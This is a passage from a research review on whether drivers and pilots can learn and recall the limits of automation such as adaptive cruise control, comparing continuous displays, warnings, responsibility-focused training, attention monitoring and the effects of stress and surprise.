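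The display brought no measurable benefit when the radar failed in rain. Drivers tended to switch ACC off when it rained, so they experienced few failures and braked in response to only 46 of them, which left little chance of detecting an effect. The design may also have contributed, since the fading colour made it harder to see the shape freeze. Seppelt and Lee concluded that fading was not an effective cue and suggested making the image coarser instead.

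The display helped with the braking limit, which was already the easier one to notice. The experiment did not establish whether the display can reveal a hidden limit such as a weakened radar signal, and this is a significant gap in the evidence.

The number of failures was also unrealistically high. Seppelt and Lee think they may have underestimated the display's benefit, because drivers whose ACC rarely fails rely on it more and would need a reminder more. They may also have overestimated it, since people may stop looking at a display that rarely shows anything important.

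### Continuous displays compared with warnings

Seppelt and Lee ended their first study by suggesting that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but the study could not compare the two because its comparison group had no warnings. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) made that comparison with 48 drivers using ACC in a simulator. Drivers given continuous information about ACC's limits relied on it more appropriately, more often acted before failures became serious, and understood the system better than drivers given discrete warnings.

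The gain in understanding is some evidence against Bainbridge's speculation that clear displays may teach operators less. A driver who watches the shape in ordinary traffic can build a mental model of how ACC behaves both when it can handle the situation and when it can't, which a chime doesn't show. But coping in an emergency without the display would be a harder test of what operators have learned than understanding the system while the display works.

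There is also good evidence for warnings. Lee and McGehee, in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Alert Modality on Driver Performance*, found that drivers could take control effectively when warned that the lead car was braking harder than ACC could match. But combining a visual icon with a sound, a vibrating seat or a pulse of the brakes led to slower braking in severe situations.

A warning also needs a threshold, and any threshold involves a tradeoff between late warnings and false ones. When real danger is rare, false warnings can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one braking event in 1,000 needs the driver to act, and a warning sounds for 99% of those events and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 events, it would sound correctly 99 times and needlessly 999 times, so about ten in every eleven warnings would be false. Drivers who had heard that many false warnings might well ignore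 a real one. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still lists what false alarm rate is unacceptable, and why pilots miss alarms, among its open questions.

A continuous display avoids much of this problem because it does not depend on a warning being triggered at the right time. It can also show that the automation has missed an obstacle. Perrier and colleagues describe ACC displays in which a small car symbol turns grey, or becomes an outline, when the system detects no vehicle ahead. A driver who sees a stopped car through the windscreen and a grey symbol on the dashboard has evidence that ACC will not brake for it. If a warning system stayed silent, the driver could equally conclude that all was well. The grey symbol helps only if the driver looks at it and knows what it means, and the designs differ between manufacturers.

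In the second of Seppelt and Lee's 2019 experiments, a combined visual and auditory display did best, ahead of a visual or auditory display alone. This may be because drivers can still hear a sound when they are looking away from the display. The auditory part also gave continuous information, so the result supports using more than one sense but does not show that a picture with an occasional chime would do as well.

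### Distraction and clutter

Those who prefer warnings argue that a driver should not have to look at information about a system that is working. Under a common guideline, no glance away from the road should last more than two seconds. At 55 mph, a car travels 49 m in that time, and after such a glance the driver in the braking example would have less than a second left to respond.

In Seppelt and Lee's first experiment, the display apparently left drivers with more attention to spare. While driving, participants listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed significance. Because the task used hearing and speech, it could not show whether the display drew drivers'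 eyes from the road.

Lee, Hoffman and colleagues tested short glances directly. Participants looked at a picture of a side mirror with one of four displays on it and judged whether a lane change would be safe. Three of the displays were based on ecological interface design (EID), including a triangular one called EID-Yield. The fourth was a plain bar whose length combined time headway and inverse time to collision.

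When 24 people had two seconds to look, the bar beat two of the EID displays on speed and accuracy, and EID-Yield matched it only after some practice. The bar also had the lowest workload. But people using it could not tell when they were wrong about unsafe gaps. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was -0.01, compared with 0.44 for EID-Yield.

In a second experiment, 32 people viewed the displays for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Accuracy with the bar fell as viewing time got shorter, while accuracy with EID-Yield stayed fairly steady and was the highest of the four. With the other two EID displays, people judged less accurately when they looked for longer, possibly because these displays contained more than people could hold in working memory. Nobody in either experiment was driving, so glances made while driving may be less effective. Still, the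 results show that clutter depends on the particular display, and that following the EID method does not guarantee a good one.

Small changes to a display can also help with one task and hinder another. Perrier and colleagues designed a speedometer with a coloured strip showing the speeds at which adaptive cruise control (ACC) could operate, and 23 drivers compared it with two designs based on existing cars. They set their speed to the legal limit about a quarter of a second faster with the new speedometer. When setting a speed below the limit, they were about a quarter of a second slower than with one of the other designs, perhaps because the new one did not show the chosen speed as a number. The researchers note that earlier experiments with displays of ACC's limits have had little influence on the cars people can buy.

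Recent research on automation transparency, meaning how well people can see what a system is doing and why, has looked for ways to add information without adding visual load. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual displays with touch signals for people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles in hazardous conditions. Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher with touch signals, alone or combined with a visual display, than with a visual display alone, and they reported no increase in workload. These ratings don't show whether they would take over at the right time. They were also monitoring, which allows more time to interpret a signal than the drivers who braked more slowly with combined warnings had.

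Other researchers doubt that more transparency is always better. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a theory that explaining an AI system can reduce users' autonomy by increasing their cognitive load. This objection applies more to text that people have to read and think about than to a shape designed for a quick glance, but a display that showed every item on Mumaw's list at once could cause the same problem.

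One response is to vary what the interface shows. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies relevant to autonomous ships, whose operators may supervise them from the shore. It found that many unsafe human actions occur in emergencies and in handovers between the ship's automation and its operator. The review proposes an interface that estimates the operator's mental state in real time and adjusts what it explains, and when, to prevent overload. Such an interface would also have limits, because if it misclassified a confused operator as overloaded, it might hide the explanation the operator needed. The review also recommends realistic simulators for training operators, who would have to learn how both the ship and the adaptive display behave.

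## The case for depending less on operators' knowledge of limits

People who want to depend less on operators' knowledge of limits doubt that training or displays can ever cover all the limits that matter. An adaptive display would itself have limits that operators had to learn. Some would teach operators their role instead of a list of limits, and some would monitor whether operators are paying attention. Others would restrict automation to conditions it can handle without help.

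### Too many limits to learn

*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) gives several reasons why drivers are unlikely to learn every limit. Manuals leave some out. DeGuzman surveyed owners of cars from 21 manufacturers, and the manuals of eight did not mention that adaptive cruise control (ACC) has limited braking power. Manufacturers also change how their systems behave through software updates, so the limits a driver has learned may become out of date. Each extra assistance system adds its own limits.

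The survey covered 102 owners of cars with ACC or lane keeping assistance (LKA) and 262 people who had never used either. Owning a system seemed to teach people little about where it fails. On questions about ACC's limits that had the same answer for every car, owners were right 47% of the time and non-owners 46%. Only 24% of owners knew that ACC lacked full braking power. Most errors were in the dangerous direction. People got 39% to 45% of questions wrong when a mistake meant overestimating the system, but fewer than 25% when it meant underestimating it.

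These scores could equally support an argument for better teaching. DeGuzman doubts that it would help because knowledge seemed to matter less once people had used a system. Non-owners who were better at telling a system's capabilities from its limits trusted it less, but among owners knowledge and trust were not significantly linked. Knowledge also did not help predict how willing either group was to text, eat or do other things while using the systems. This evidence is fairly weak, because only 43 owners answered the questions about distraction and a survey cannot show what drivers would do on the road. DeGuzman also cites a 2015 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers who knew that ACC ignores stationary vehicles took over sooner when they came up behind one. Knowing a particular limit can therefore help, but a driver may not be able to keep forty of them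 in mind.

### Drivers who looked but did not act

A test-track study by Volvo Cars suggests that a driver who knows a limit and sees the hazard may still not respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that steered itself and followed a lead car at about 70 km/h. The car performed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

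In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. The car gave no reminders to watch the road. More than a third of the drivers looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because the researchers had programmed the car to brake for the obstacle. Only one driver had begun to steer before the car braked.

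The car did not brake for the obstacle in the other two experiments. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The 60 drivers in the third took a 30-minute classroom course, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive. The course explained, with videos, that the car would not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. All 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away too long, and half of those in the third experiment also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

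| Experiment | Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Classroom course | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Classroom course | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Classroom course | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Classroom course | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
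| Both | | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders improved attention. No driver in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and the reminders about hands also worked. But more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed, and Victor and colleagues report that these drivers were looking at the obstacle. The differences between the rows of the table are not statistically significant.

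The researchers attribute the crashes to drivers' mistaken expectations. A driver may see the obstacle and remember that the car has limits, but still expect it to cope because it has coped with everything for half an hour. By the time the driver realises the car won't cope, it is too late to brake. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the classroom course, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking that "it might handle this". Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and those who crashed may have cited trust as an excuse.

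Experiencing an earlier failure did not correct the expectation. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Experience of one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or their trust may have recovered in the meantime.

Mistaken expectation is a plausible but probably incomplete explanation. Of the drivers who crashed after the course, 38% had glanced away in the last five seconds before the obstacle, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Some of the drivers who crashed may therefore have lost time by looking elsewhere. Supervising automation also seems to slow people's responses more generally. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when supervising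 Level 2 automation than when driving themselves.

The 28% figure is not an estimate of what would happen on public roads, because the participants knew they were in a test, there was no other traffic, and a safety driver was on board. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. The study also does not show how many crashes the instruction prevented, because no uninstructed group faced an obstacle that the car would not brake for.

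The study is often relevant to arguments against teaching limits, but its classroom course also taught responsibility, telling drivers that they had to monitor the road and intervene whenever needed. The crashes therefore suggest that responsibility-focused training and attention monitoring are not complete solutions either. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either make automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay in charge.

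### Teaching the role instead of the limits

Some evidence suggests that drivers gain at least as much from a lesson about their role as from a list of limits. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared two eight-minute videos about two advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping assistance (LKA). The limitation-focused video covered 20 situations in which ACC may fail and 21 in which LKA may fail. The responsibility-focused video showed only two situations. In one, a slower car cut in while the driver was looking at a phone, and in the other, the driver's car drifted out of its lane where the markings were missing. Each scene ended in a collision and then played again with an attentive driver who avoided it.

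The researchers analysed the responses of 61 people, who watched dashcam clips, half of which required a takeover, and said whether they would take over in each situation. People who had seen two examples did about as well as people who had seen 41, with no significant difference in how well they chose when to take over or in how well they knew the limits. A sample of this size could miss a moderate difference, so the result does not establish that the videos were equally good.

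The list also made people more pessimistic. Immediately after watching it, they leaned towards taking over whether or not the clip required it, and they trusted the systems less in situations the systems could handle. In interviews, 15 of them complained that there were too many limits, and one said there were "just too many negative possibilities". Seven of the 16 newcomers in this group became less interested in using the systems, compared with about one in eight people in each of the other groups. However, statistical tests found no significant link between the type of video and interest.

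A list of limits can also make people less cautious. Two newcomers who had seen the 41 limits said they would feel more comfortable doing other things in situations that were not on the list. One called these situations a metaphorical green light. This conclusion is dangerous if the list is incomplete, as many manuals are. The responsibility-focused video did not prevent such reasoning either, since some people in both groups said they would do more distracting things while using the systems.

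Zheng, Mason, Classen and Giang (2023) found signs of disuse in people's behaviour as well as in their opinions. DeGuzman reports that they gave drivers in a simulator basic training on ACC, including its limits, and gave some of them extra material on the driver's role and responsibility. Drivers who received the extra material used and trusted ACC more, while training on limits alone was associated with more disuse. This is good evidence that a list of limits works better with an explanation of the driver's role, but weaker evidence that the list itself caused disuse, because both groups received one. Higher use is also desirable only if drivers supervise the system properly.

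### What drivers did after each kind of training

DeGuzman's simulator study measured supervision directly. Fourteen people received no training, 13 watched a video focused on limitations and 13 watched one focused on responsibility. All then drove with ACC and LKA while a tablet offered a task that required searching lists of phrases. An eye tracker monitored their attention. A red icon appeared after they had looked away from the road for three seconds, and beeping began after four.

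Each driver met eight events in which the car had to slow down, and in half of them ACC could not brake hard enough. Cues in the traffic preceded each event. For example, a car closing on a slow lorry in the next lane would probably pull out. Both videos covered vehicles changing lanes but not vehicles ahead braking suddenly.

| Measure | Responsibility-focused compared with no training | Responsibility-focused compared with limitation-focused |
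|---|---|---|
| Glances of 3 s or more at the tablet before the cues appeared | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Glances of 3 s or more at the tablet after the cues appeared | 84% fewer | No significant difference |
| Timing of takeovers | Earlier | Earlier |
| Odds of anticipating a lane change | 4.73 times higher | No significant difference |
| Odds of anticipating sudden braking | No significant difference | No significant difference |
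| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Limitation-focused training was not significantly better than no training on any of these measures. Drivers counted as anticipating an event if they acted or visibly prepared to act before it clearly began, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake. The odds of anticipating an event are the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 13.8, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

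These results make responsibility-focused training look better than the online comparison did, because they are based on behaviour and the advantage appeared even though all the drivers had attention monitoring. Takeovers were earlier with both kinds of event, but anticipation improved only with the kind shown in the video, so the drivers may have learned to recognise an example as well as to take their role more seriously.

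Training did not affect DeGuzman's overall indicator of safe driving, the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead. It also did not affect whether drivers took over at all. There were 16 collisions, too few to analyse separately.

Two features of the study may have favoured responsibility-focused training. The video for that training showed moving scenes with a filmed driver, while the other video used still pictures, so people may have paid more attention to it. The monitoring system also missed about 39% of the glances that should have triggered the red icon, which left more room for training to help than a better monitor would have. The thesis had 40 participants, a small sample for comparing three groups. The journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), also reports benefits from responsibility-focused training but not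 from limitation-focused training.

### When a reminder made little difference

A larger experiment on Level 3 automation found almost no effect from stressing responsibility (Souders, Agrawal and Peeta, 2022, *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*). The 134 people who completed it watched a video on the driver's role at each level of automation and on the simulated system's capabilities and limits. For half of them, the video ended with a reminder to stay attentive and ready to take over. For the other half, it ended with the possible benefits of more advanced automation, which the researchers expected to make people overestimate the system.

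The two groups watched the road about equally and took over about equally well. The only clear difference was that people who had heard about future benefits said they were more familiar with such systems. In both groups, drivers watched the road less over the three drives, but they took over with more time left before a possible collision. The researchers attribute that improvement to practice, but everyone met the events in the same order, so differences between the events may explain some of it.

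This result contradicts DeGuzman's less directly than it first appears to. Both groups had already learned about the driver's role, so the experiment tested only the effect of one more reminder. The car also gave an alert before each event, which may have compensated for any difference in attention. Drivers also received mixed signals, because the researchers told them that their pay depended both on safety and on how many arithmetic problems they solved during the drive. The study does suggest that a closing message about responsibility will have little effect by itself, and many carmakers' warnings consist of little more than such a message.

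### Monitoring attention

Unlike lessons, attention monitoring can help with limits that nobody listed in advance, because a driver who is watching the road has some chance of noticing any visible hazard.

Its main weakness is timing. DeGuzman cites tests by the American Automobile Association in which commercial systems took an average of 4.1 to 8.1 seconds to alert a driver who had looked away. At 55 mph, a car travels about 100 to 200 m in that time. The driver in the worked braking example had only 2.8 seconds to start braking, so even the fastest of these alerts could come too late. Shorter thresholds are possible, but DeGuzman lengthened an initial two-second threshold for the visual alert because people in pilot tests found the frequent alerts frustrating.

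Some systems switch themselves off when a driver ignores their alerts. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while on the phone or listening to music, after which the car would beep and "kick you out". Switching off may discourage misuse over time, but it also hands the driving back to someone the system has just classed as inattentive. Checks that rely on steering force can also cause unintended takeovers. Another driver found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without switching off Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. But weak checks also cause problems and have led to a recall in the United States.

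Most monitors measure where drivers look or whether they are holding the wheel, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study could watch the road, hold the wheel and still crash. A European patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), proposes evaluating the risk that a driver expects more from the automation than it can do. That would address the right problem, but a driver's expectations are much harder to measure than where the driver is looking.

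Monitoring could also allow automation to serve as a backup. de Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has studied designs in which the human drives and the automation takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. To discourage drivers from relying on this backup, the car would not indicate when it was available. Drivers would keep their skills and their awareness of the traffic, which addresses much of Bainbridge's complaint about operators who only monitor. But they would give up the relief from driving that leads many people to buy automation.

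### Restricting the automation

Restricting the automation is the most direct way to reduce what operators need to know, and safety engineers rank such measures above warnings and training. Level 3 driving systems take this approach. According to slides from NHTSA, they work within an operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed them for, and prompt the user to take over as the car approaches the edge of that domain. The user should never have to respond in a time-critical situation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires at least ten seconds for this handover, more than three times what the driver had in the braking example.

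A restriction of this kind means that the system, rather than the driver, has to recognise the limit. This works well for limits the system can check easily, such as its speed or the type of road, but less well for hidden sensor limits and faults. The navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* went on plotting a false course after it lost GPS, and a similar failure in a car might never trigger a request to take over. The open issues listed in NHTSA's slides include rare and unusual situations and how much time a user needs.

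The first Volvo experiment shows both the appeal and the difficulty of automatic protection. Of the 30 drivers, 24 did nothing about the obstacle, but the car braked, so none of them hit it. However, the researchers knew where the obstacle was and triggered the braking from the car's GPS position. A car on a public road would have to detect the obstacle itself, and failure to detect things is one of the limits drivers are supposed to watch for.

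Even with restriction, drivers must still learn to tell which mode is active. DeGuzman points out that a car with a Level 3 system may also have Level 2 assistance, so the driver's responsibility can change during a single trip. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road when the system relies on the driver to monitor it. Knowing which mode is active is simpler than knowing 41 limits, but the consequences of a mistake are at least as serious.

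### Responsibility and blame

One could object that teaching responsibility protects manufacturers more than drivers. DeGuzman observes that carmakers may be more willing to distribute training that focuses less on their technology's limits and more on the driver's responsibility. Casner and Hutchins advised telling drivers that they will probably be held responsible for whatever happens, and DeGuzman suggests that emphasising this could deter people from disengaging. A company could use the same message to defend itself after a crash that a better design would have prevented.

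Leaving the message out would not help drivers, however. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise whatever the training says, and some people do not know this. Four newcomers in the online comparison said the videos had taught them to keep their hands on the wheel. Without that information, they would have had the same duty but been less likely to carry it out. DeGuzman's simulator results also suggest that the message is useful for more than assigning fault, because it can change where drivers look.

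The objection is much stronger when manufacturers rely on drivers' responsibility instead of making the design safer. It is reasonable to expect a driver to put down a phone, but less reasonable to expect every driver to recognise, within about three seconds, that a car which has handled everything for half an hour will not handle the situation ahead. When more than a quarter of instructed drivers fail at a task, as they did on the Volvo test track, the failure is predictable, and manufacturers share responsibility for giving people that task. They can teach drivers their role honestly only if they also say plainly what the car cannot do and keep reducing those limits.

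## Whether learned limits can be recalled months later and under stress

Even a clear explanation of what a car cannot do helps only if the driver remembers it when it matters. Wang and colleagues tested drivers immediately after training. In the Volvo test-track study, most drivers who took the course beforehand did so no more than two weeks before the drive. In everyday use, a driver may first encounter a particular limit a year after learning about it.

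Suppose a driver is taught that adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not detect stopped vehicles, and months later comes up behind a stationary queue with ACC on. The driver may have forgotten the limit, or may still have it in long-term memory but recall it too late to brake. The driver may also remember it in time but be so busy with a ringing phone and a lorry alongside that too little working memory is left to act on it. These problems need different remedies: refresher lessons for forgetting, practice with realistic cues for slow recall, and fewer things to attend to for overload.

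### Limits that drivers never meet

The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from ordinary use of ACC. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used the system as they read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, with large gains at first and smaller ones with practice. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, about three and a half hours of driving. But limits that the drivers did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models.

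This is a serious problem for limitation-focused training, because drivers most need to be taught the limits that they won't learn from everyday driving. However, the study was small and examined drivers' beliefs about ACC. The drivers never encountered the limits they forgot, so the study cannot show whether they would have failed to notice them on the road.

Forgetting can also start early. Beggiato's dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes another experiment, in which drivers who knew the system's limits paid less attention to a side task when one of those limits arose. Drivers without this information did so only after they had encountered the limit once. But limits that drivers had learned about and that did not occur tended to drop out of their mental models, and the drivers' situation awareness was already lower by the second trial.

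Longer experience does not reliably make up for poor initial knowledge. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* followed drivers for six months. Those who started with little knowledge did not improve, and some understood the technology less well at the end. Knowledge scores did not predict how drivers handled unusual situations in a simulator, although the sample was probably too small to detect a link.

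People can retain a practised skill for much longer. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people to run a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set ranges. The participants monitored the controllers and took over when something failed, for example when nitrogen leaked. Eight months later, 17 of them were tested again without practising in between. The researchers had expected a general decline in performance but did not find one. When faults were complex, however, participants concentrated more on controlling the cabin air, their main task, and gave less attention to their other duties.

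Sauer and colleagues' result probably differs from Beggiato and colleagues' partly because their participants had trained extensively on the task, while the drivers had only read about limits they never encountered. Sauer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people forgot step-by-step procedures more easily than skills that involve continuous control. Drivers are therefore unlikely to forget how to brake, but they may well forget that a particular situation calls for it.

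The interface also contributed to the life support result. The screen showed a diagram of the system with its gas flows, a history of each variable, and an alarm for any variable that left its safe range. People returning after eight months could read much of what they needed from the screen, so the experiment does not show that training alone preserved their performance.

### What acute stress does to memory

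An operator who has retained the knowledge must still retrieve it, perhaps in an emergency. Shields, Sazma and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, combined 113 studies covering a total of 6,216 participants. Episodic memory is memory for past events, and researchers usually test it by asking people to recall or recognise words, pictures or stories they studied earlier. Stress impaired retrieval across the 31 studies that applied it just before or during the memory test.

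Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) analysed 34 studies of stress and working memory, with 1,353 participants. Stress impaired working memory overall, but mainly in demanding tasks, such as judging whether each item in a series matches the one three places earlier. In easier tasks, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Both analyses report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average scores of the stressed and unstressed groups divided by the standard deviation of their scores. The table converts each value into the percentile of the unstressed group at which the average stressed person would score, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The 50th percentile corresponds to no effect of stress.

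| Ability tested | Effect of stress (*g*) | Average stressed person's position in the unstressed group |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving something learned earlier | -0.215 | 41st percentile |
| Working memory, all tasks | -0.197 | 42nd percentile |
| Working memory, demanding tasks | -0.303 | 38th percentile |
| Working memory, easier tasks | -0.049 | 48th percentile |

These small effects suggest that stress makes memory failures somewhat more common but doesn't make people in an emergency forget everything they were taught. The difference between demanding and easier tasks matters more for automation. A driver who only has to brake when the car ahead does may lose little under stress, but one who has to work out why the car is accelerating, what the radar can detect and whether the next lane is free has far more to hold in mind.

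The effect on working memory also grew by about 0.006 for each minute after the stress began. Some stress hormones act on the brain within seconds, but cortisol takes roughly 15 to 60 minutes to rise. The working-memory figures therefore apply more to a crew half an hour into an emergency than to the driver in the braking example, who has 2.8 seconds.

### Laboratory stress and real emergencies

Researchers cannot ethically make people fear for their lives, so most laboratory stressors are fairly mild. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas graded them by severity. They rated watching a stressful video as low and putting a hand in ice water under observation as moderate. The Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel, ranked one step higher. Only a few extreme procedures got the top grade, including 90 minutes of induced hypothermia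 and an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Studies of pilots use the same methods. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 21 pilots the Trier test and another 21 a version without the stress, then tested their working memory.

A cockpit emergency is more severe than a laboratory stressor, and its danger comes from the problem the crew has to solve, whereas a laboratory stressor usually has nothing to do with the memory test. An emergency also interrupts other work without notice. But participants in memory experiments have often studied their material only once, while pilots have rehearsed emergency procedures for years. Greater danger could make the effect of stress larger and long rehearsal could make it smaller, so neither meta-analysis can predict how often a pilot or driver will fail to recall an automation limit. Many direct tests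 show that stress impairs memory in the laboratory, but the claim that it makes operators forget the limits of their automation is an inference.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It begins within about a tenth of a second with a reflex that includes blinking and tensing the shoulders, and a wider stress response follows if the threat continues. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. Automation limits can cause surprise without startle. For example, if rain hides the car ahead from the radar, ACC may gently speed up when the driver doesn't expect it to, without any loud noise or flash.

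According to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), people interpret events within a frame, a set of connected knowledge and procedures active at the time. When events no longer fit the frame, a person has to find another one before the right procedure comes to mind. This takes effort, and stress can make it harder.

Landman and colleagues tested the idea with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots first learned a standard recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight unusual situations, four of them stalls. Each pilot then experienced another stall twice, once announced in advance and once by surprise, in an order that varied between pilots. Before the surprise stall, the pilots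 believed that the stall exercises were over and that a study of spatial disorientation had begun. Just as the stall started, the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, which drew their eyes away from the instruments.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly in the expected stall | Pilots who did it correctly in the unexpected stall |
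|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, then level out without stalling again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The pilots completed 46 of 80 steps correctly when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they did not. Fourteen did worse in the unexpected stall, and nobody did better.

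Forgetting cannot explain this, because the pilots had practised stall recovery earlier in the same session. Fear is also an unlikely explanation. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls, and self-rated anxiety did not differ significantly between them, but average surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10. One pilot reported that he "had to think for a moment and regain control". The experiment therefore directly tests whether surprise can keep people from applying what they know, and the effect was large.

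The consequences were milder than the table suggests. Every pilot recovered, and none came close to the aircraft's critical safety limits. They lost an average of 1,693 feet in the unexpected stall and 1,508 feet in the expected one. Their first response took 4.1 seconds in the unexpected stall, compared with 2.0 in the expected one, but some of that delay must come from looking away from the instruments. Many pilots also missed steps in the expected stall, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise.

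Applying the stall result to drivers of automated cars requires an inference, because a stall is not an automation limit. The problem is similar, though, since the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track seem to have expected the car to cope, much as the pilots expected a disorientation exercise. An extra two-second delay would use up most of the time available in the braking example.

Startle affects performance differently. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight simulated scenarios while listening to spoken digits. They pressed a button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. Slower or less accurate presses indicated that the pilots had less attention to spare than when parked on the runway. The table gives the averages for five of the scenarios.

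| Event | Startle (1 to 5) | Surprise (1 to 5) | Extra reaction time | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | 30 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | 10 points |
| Main flight display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | 2 points |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | 5 points |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | 2 points |

After allowing for differences between pilots and events, Chen and colleagues found that each additional point of startle was associated with a further delay of about 0.05 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. But the lightning strike, the most startling event, took little of the pilots' attention, while the engine failure took a great deal because they had to keep the aircraft under control. Dealing with a problem seems to load working memory much more than being startled does.

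Chen and colleagues' result on surprise does not contradict Landman and colleagues' experiment. The first study measured how much attention pilots had left for another task, while the second measured whether they carried out the right procedure. A pilot can respond quickly to the digits in the other task and still misunderstand the situation.

### Procedures and system knowledge under noise

Training could reduce the load on working memory by giving operators a procedure to follow, which saves them from reasoning from scratch. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, tested this with the simulated life support system. Two groups trained for six hours. One group's training emphasised how the system works, which supports what Rasmussen calls knowledge-based behaviour, and the other's emphasised procedures, which support rule-based behaviour.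 Both groups then ran the system for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour, and dealt with familiar and unfamiliar faults.

People who had learned how the system works controlled it better than people who had learned procedures, especially when faults were complex or unfamiliar. Those who had learned procedures did better on lower-priority tasks that required planning and divided attention, and noise impaired them less.

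This fits the meta-analysis of working memory, because reasoning about a fault uses more working memory than following a procedure and so should be more vulnerable to stress. It also fits what Sauer and colleagues call compensatory control, in which people under strain protect their most important task and neglect others. A test that measures only the main task may therefore miss the effect of stress until the operator has no less important tasks left to neglect.

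This experiment comes closest to testing whether people can use, under stress, what they have learned about automation, because it combined automatic controllers, realistic faults and a stressor. But the stressor was an hour of noise, which is tiring rather than frightening. The participants had also finished their training recently, whereas a driver who meets a limit a year after a lesson has to cope with both the delay and the stress. Hockey and colleagues concluded that operators in safety-critical jobs should learn both procedures and how the system works.

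### Displays under stress

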